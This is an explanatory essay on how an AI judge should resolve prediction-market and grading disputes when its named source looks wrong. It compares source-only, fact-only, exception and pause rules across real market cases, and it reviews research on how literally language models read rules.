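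Posner and Saran's follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The judge had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. A firm rule might apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case.

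GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for the judges. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Posner doesn't think this makes GPT-5 the better judge. In his lecture he said that law students are rigid too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He attributes the model's rigidity to learning from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons in published opinions, and not from the pressures and motives that also shape decisions. That may be a loss in a criminal appeal. But in a contract or a market between strangers, where people have staked money on the published terms, a judge's indifference to a sympathetic loser is more a strength than a flaw.

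AI judges don't always follow a faulty source to the letter. GPT-4o was a formalist in the war crimes case, but when Lee and colleagues gave it false answer keys, it often refused to apply them. These findings are compatible because a sympathetic defendant gives a judge a reason to want a different result, while a false key contradicts something the model has learned. GPT-5 was strict in both settings, but two experiments aren't enough to show that the same trait was responsible.

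### When a rule's wording and purpose conflict

Other experiments come closer to the choice between a rule's wording and its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; revised August 2026) tested 13 models on short stories about rules. In one story, an apartment has a rule against shoes, introduced to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the wording and the purpose, and a visitor with clean bare feet violates neither. The wording and the purpose conflict in the other two cases, where a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the wording and one with filthy bare feet defeats only the purpose.

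In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both the rule's wording and its purpose influenced people and models. With stories already published online, violating the wording raised the models' ratings by about 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised them by about 1.7 to 2.6. With new stories that the researchers wrote, which the models couldn't have seen in training, the two effects were closer, at about 2.6 to 3.5 points for wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for purpose. People also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, which nobody had predicted.

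In another experiment, the models had to answer yes or no, and were told either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15. They answered with a single number in both cases, so the instruction couldn't change how long they thought. The table shows how often two of the models judged that the rule had been broken. A judge that looked only at the wording would score 100% and 0%, and one that looked only at the purpose would score the reverse.

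| Model and instruction | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |

Claude 3 Opus's verdicts were close to strictly literal, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's barely leaned either way. An irrelevant remark about time moved Gemini's verdicts on harmless breaches by 16 percentage points but had no effect on those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. A market's creator could therefore change how literally the judge interprets the rules by switching models or adding a stray sentence to the prompt.

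These four models are old, but newer ones also respond to both wording and purpose. Nunes and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning done by five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found little change in most. With Sonnet 5, the influence of the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that a breach of the wording settled every case. The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, which tended to cover the wording and seldom the purpose, even in stories where only the purpose was at stake. Someone who audits a judge by reading its reasons could therefore think it more literal than it is.

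A group of newer, smaller models closely matched people's average ratings across different prompts and rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Half of the situations were easy because wording and purpose agreed, which must have raised the correlation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on what the words of a legal text ordinarily mean and found at best a moderate correlation, too weak for the models to serve as an authority in court. An AI judge may weigh a rule's purpose much as people do and still misread one of its words.

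None of these experiments included a faulty source. The stories about rules also stated the purpose, while the tutoring company's prompt leaves the model to guess why there is a key. Everyone in the stories also agrees that the shoes are new and the floor is clean. A model that excuses the new shoes might still mark Canberra wrong, because excusing the shoes doesn't require deciding that anyone made a mistake.

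## How do the possible rules compare on the same cases?

Models differ in how literally they read a rule, so the people who set up an AI judge should tell it what to do when the source looks wrong. They have four main options:

- Source only. The judge gives the answer that the named source shows at the time of the ruling, whatever other evidence shows.
- Fact only. The judge decides whether the event in the question happened, and treats the named source as one piece of evidence among others.
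- Exceptions. The judge follows the source unless evidence that both sides can inspect proves a manifest error or tampering. Tampering here means a change that the publisher didn't authorize.
- Pause. The judge follows the source unless strong evidence contradicts it. In that case the judge doesn't rule, but waits for a set time or passes the case to a named person.

The exceptions rule demands proof and the pause rule only strong evidence, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a mistaken override.

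The table applies each rule to six cases, using the evidence that was public when the ruling was due. In the Strategy case, it uses the market's original rules and assumes the judge has seen the company's filing.

| Case | Source only | Fact only | Exceptions | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key that lists Sydney | Canberra is wrong | Canberra is right | Canberra is right | Ask the teacher |
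| End of the US shutdown | 13 November | 12 November | 13 November | 13 November |
| Strategy's bitcoin sale in May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian capture of Myrnohrad | Yes | No | Yes | Wait, then No |
| Paris temperature on 15 April | 21.9°C | 18.8°C | Close call | Ask Météo-France |
| Venezuelan election | Maduro | González | Maduro | Wait, perhaps until 31 December |

All the rules give Yes for Strategy because the company confirmed the sale. That dispute was about a condition Polymarket added later, so a judge needs a separate instruction on whether to apply such additions.

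The fact-only rule is the only one that gives 12 November for the shutdown market. Traders were betting on when OPM would announce the end of the shutdown, so a ruling for the 12th would have settled a different bet, on when the shutdown actually ended.

In the Myrnohrad case, the judge would have had reason for suspicion but no proof, because the institute disowned the edit only after the market had paid out. The exceptions rule therefore fails there, but a one-day pause would have been enough.

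The Paris case is close because a judge could reasonably find the evidence of tampering conclusive or merely strong. Under the pause rule, the judge wouldn't have to decide which it was, and Météo-France would have time to inspect its thermometer.

Waiting helps less in the Venezuela case, because the electoral council stood by its announcement. The council had made the announcement deliberately, so the exception for tampering doesn't apply. The courts' exception for fraud would cover a dishonest council, but the judge would have to establish that the council was dishonest. The table treats the council as the only source, although the real market also accepted a consensus of credible reporting.

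### Errors, delays and pressure

Suppose a judge handles 10,000 yes-no cases. The source is wrong in 200 of them, and the judge's own view is wrong in 50, independently of the source. Under the exceptions rule, suppose the judge can prove half of the source's mistakes and wrongly overrides it five times. Under the pause rule, suppose every disagreement goes to a person who always rules correctly.

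| Rule | Wrong rulings | Delayed rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 200 | 0 |
| Fact only | 50 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 105 | 0 |
| Pause | 1 | 248 |

The one error left under the pause rule occurs when the judge and the source make the same mistake, so nothing prompts the judge to stop. A worse judge, wrong in 1,000 cases, would make 1,000 wrong rulings under the fact-only rule but only 20 under the pause rule. However, the pause rule would delay 1,160 cases, and few organizations could find enough people to review them.

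Rulings are easiest to predict under the source-only rule, because a trader has to forecast only what the source will show. Under the fact-only rule, the trader also has to guess how a model will weigh conflicting reports. The exceptions rule adds less uncertainty, but it still adds some, because even senior judges disagree about which errors are manifest.

A delay can be cheaper than it feels. According to the trading site NexusFi, a dispute on Kalshi adds hours to days to settlement, and traders' money stays locked up until then. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $1 million for three days costs them about $410. The delay hurts more if they need the money that week.

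The source-only rule rewards people who doctor the source, and the fact-only rule rewards people who forge evidence. The pause rule makes both frauds harder, but a trader who is about to lose can post a faked video to stop the payout, hoping that the reviewer will be easier to persuade than the page would be to alter.

The choice of reviewer therefore matters a great deal. On Kalshi, a committee of the exchange's board can make binding decisions on disputed outcomes. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that traders cannot appeal to an independent body. Polymarket's reviewers are UMA's voters, some of whom have bet on the result.

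### How the stakes change the choice

In a practice quiz, the exceptions rule works well. The grader can award the mark for Canberra and leave a note, and if it overrides a correct answer key by mistake, the teacher can reverse the mark the next day. Making thirty pupils wait for the teacher would do more harm than an occasional wrong mark.

When developers use grading to train a model, they have the model answer thousands of questions and reinforce the answers that the grader marks correct. If the grader follows a wrong answer key, training pushes the model towards false answers. If the grader rules by its own view of the facts, training reinforces whatever convinces the grader, including wrong answers stated confidently.

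Not every question has to be graded in training, so the developer can drop any question on which the grader and the key disagree. In the example above, that removes 248 of 10,000 questions, or about 2.5%. Of these, 199 have false keys and 49 are sound questions that the grader got wrong. Those 49 are probably among the hardest in the set, and the developer may want them most, so it is worth having a person check the discarded questions if there is time.

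The pause rule is the right one for a payout of millions, because the money may be impossible to recover once it is paid. A larger sum also gives people more reason to forge evidence, so a judge should be slower to override the source on its own authority than it would be in a quiz. But the pause needs an end date and a default result, or a losing trader could keep the winners from their money for months.

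### What the rules can settle in advance

Drafters can write clauses to deal with many faulty sources before anyone bets. Some of the most detailed are in the standard terms for commodity contracts published by a trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA, 2005). Firms still use these terms in contracts tied to the price of oil, metals or grain, and ISDA (2026) published a new version of the accompanying list of reference prices in June.

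Contracts commonly include a ranked list of backup sources. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports contracts, lists its sources "in hierarchical order", starting with the governing body of the competition. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by 30 November 2025, displayed by Struct, listed the institute's map first. If that was unavailable, the judge could use a rival map, DeepStateMap, and if both were permanently unavailable, a consensus of credible reporting.

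These backups help only if the first source disappears. A map with a false edit is still available, so the judge would never consult the rival map.

ISDA's terms can avoid this problem for prices. The two parties can agree on a percentage, and if the published price differs from dealers' quotations by that much, the contract treats the source as having failed. Suppose the dairy and its buyer choose 10%. If the trade journal prints €4.10 a litre and dealers quote €0.41, the contract moves to its backups, and neither side has to prove a mistake.

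Unless the parties choose otherwise, the backups apply in this order:

1. Another published price, if the parties named one.
2. A wait of up to two business days for the source to publish, while the parties try to agree on a price.
3. Quotations from dealers.
4. Termination of the contract, with neither side at fault.

A status page has no percentage to compare, but the Eastport rules could treat the page as failed if two named newspapers report that the bridge is open.

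A correction window sets how long the publisher has to fix a mistake. Under ISDA's terms, a correction counts if the publisher issues it within 30 days of publishing the original price, or 90 days for weather contracts. Either party then has 30 days to claim the difference, and the other must pay it within three business days, with interest. A party can't use this clause just by arguing that the figure was wrong, because only the publisher's correction counts.

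The clause therefore depends on what publishers are willing to correct. Fastmarkets' *Price Corrections and Delays Policy* (2025) commits the company to republishing an incorrect price as soon as possible and announcing the change to subscribers and non-subscribers. Platts, another price publisher, has an archived *Methodology References* page that limits corrections to technical errors and data that outside suppliers have corrected. Platts would fix a misplaced decimal point, but not an honest estimate that later information contradicted.

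ISDA's system works because two firms that know each other can repay money after a correction. A blockchain market has to stop accepting corrections before it pays.

A finality time is the last moment when the judge reads the source. One Kalshi contract uses whatever the source shows at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the expiration date, which can be up to a week after the date named in the contract. This gap makes the deadline for evidence later than the deadline for the event. With a week's gap, Strategy would have had until 31 May to sell bitcoin, and the judge would have had until 7 June to find out whether it had.

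An error clause needs to define what counts as an error. The Myrnohrad contract for 30 November excluded glitches and errors, as the August one had, but it also stated that if Russia captured the town and then lost it, the loss wouldn't count. If the town turns red on the map overnight and changes back in the morning, the judge has to decide whether the change was a glitch or a capture followed by a retreat. The drafter could have avoided this by counting only the institute's final map for each day.

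Drafters can also name the wrong source. *Why Is Kalshi Saying A School District Is The Source*, a post in the newsletter Next Event Horizon, describes a market on the total points in a game between the San Francisco 49ers and the Los Angeles Chargers. Kalshi's page listed the San Francisco Unified School District as the source. Kalshi said this was a display problem, not an error in the contract, and the page named the NFL by the end of the morning. Even a source-only judge needs permission to correct a mistake like this, or it would have to rely on the school district for the score.

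To discourage tampering, Kalshi bars a source's employees and anyone able to influence the outcome from trading on contracts that rely on that source. The ban covers a mapmaker who edits the map and a trader who heats a thermometer, but Kalshi can enforce it only against people it can identify.

### Why refunds are difficult

A refund clause applies when nobody can settle the outcome, but returning what everyone paid is often impossible. Suppose two traders create a pair of shares for $1, one paying 40 cents for Yes and the other 60 cents for No. The first trader then sells the Yes share for 95 cents and leaves. The two people now holding the shares have paid $1.55 between them, but the market holds only $1.

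Splitting the dollar equally is simple but can reward fraud. Someone who bought Yes on Myrnohrad at 0.3 cents would only have to make the map unreliable enough to cancel the market to receive 50 cents, about 167 times the stake.

Settling at the last price before the trouble began avoids this, because the 0.3-cent share would still be worth about 0.3 cents. Kalshi's rules allow it to settle at the last traded price if it considers an outcome unresolvable, according to DeFi Rate. Kalshi also used the last price before a death to settle an Iran-related contract with about $21.7 million in trading. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi added this method to its general rulebook in March 2026 and allowed its review committee to set a fair value if needed.

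The drafter still has to specify the cut-off time. In the shutdown market, the price of Yes for 12 November fell sharply within a few hours, so moving the cut-off from early evening to midnight would have given most of the money to the other side.

### What US regulators ask of a source

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American exchanges such as Kalshi. Under its regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For futures settled in cash, the CFTC's older *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* called for a price series that is "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely". The Paris thermometer's readings would have been publicly available and timely, but anyone who could reach the thermometer with a heater could change them.

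In March 2026 the CFTC's staff encouraged exchanges to settle contracts by official league data or government reports rather than by a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined sources", according to ZwillGen's *CFTC Looks to Add Regulatory Guardrails to Prediction Markets* (2026). This is good advice for sports, where the league decides the official score, but it would have been bad in Venezuela, where the government's source was the problem.

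Exchanges also reuse their contract terms. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports that exchanges listed about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with about five a year between 2006 and 2020. In July 2026 the CFTC's staff told exchanges to stop filing broad templates that cover many possible contracts. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) explains that such filings make it hard for the staff to see whether an exchange has properly evaluated its data sources.

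The requirement closest to a rule about faulty sources applies after a contract is listed. According to PocketLaw's *Additional requirements for cash-settled contracts*, an exchange that settles contracts in cash against an index must monitor the index and try in good faith to resolve any threat of manipulation or disruption, amending the contract's terms if necessary. The power to amend terms could protect traders from a doctored source, but an exchange could also use it to change a bet halfway through, as Polymarket did with Strategy.

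On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on when contracts about certain activities are against the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The activities include war, terrorism and gaming, and the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Under the June proposal, the CFTC would have considered whether a contract presented particular risks of "settlement integrity deficits", according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*. A contract on the capture of a Ukrainian town that is settled by one editable map would be an obvious candidate for that concern.

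None of these requirements tells an exchange which of the four rules its judge should use.

### A short instruction for an AI judge

The following instruction combines the pause rule with narrow exceptions. It is for a market on a real event where the source only gives evidence of the outcome. The drafter fills in the brackets before trading begins.

1. Decide whether [event] happened by [deadline]. Use [source] as the main evidence.
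2. Read the source at [reading time], including any correction its publisher has made by then. If it is unavailable, use [backup source].
3. Follow the source unless its publisher has disowned the entry, or evidence open to both sides proves a manifest error or tampering. If so, use the correct answer, provided the evidence leaves only one.
4. If strong evidence contradicts the source but falls short of proof, or if the right answer is unclear, do not rule. Send the evidence to [reviewer].
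5. If the reviewer has not decided by [final date], settle at the last price before the conflict arose.
6. Report separately your ruling, what the source showed, and what the other evidence shows.

Line 6 lets people count how often the source and the facts differed, which they would need to know before giving the judge more freedom. For a bet on what a page will show, the drafter would rewrite line 1 so that the event is what the page says, and a late update would no longer be an error.

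The instruction would handle the Venezuelan election badly if the electoral council were the named source. The council's announcement is available, and the council will never disown it. The opposition's tally sheets are strong evidence against the announced result, but the result is still in dispute, so the judge would send the case to the reviewer. The reviewer would then have to decide who won, and both sides would have strong reasons to pressure that person.

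If the reviewer can't decide by 31 December, the market settles at the last price before the announcement. Maduro's shares were trading at roughly 75 to 80 cents at that point, so his backers would receive most of the money. Someone who had paid 20 cents a share for González, and was right about the vote, would get back little more than they paid.

An even split would treat that trader better, but it would again reward tampering with long shots. The better fix is to name a source the council doesn't control, which the drafter has to do before the election.
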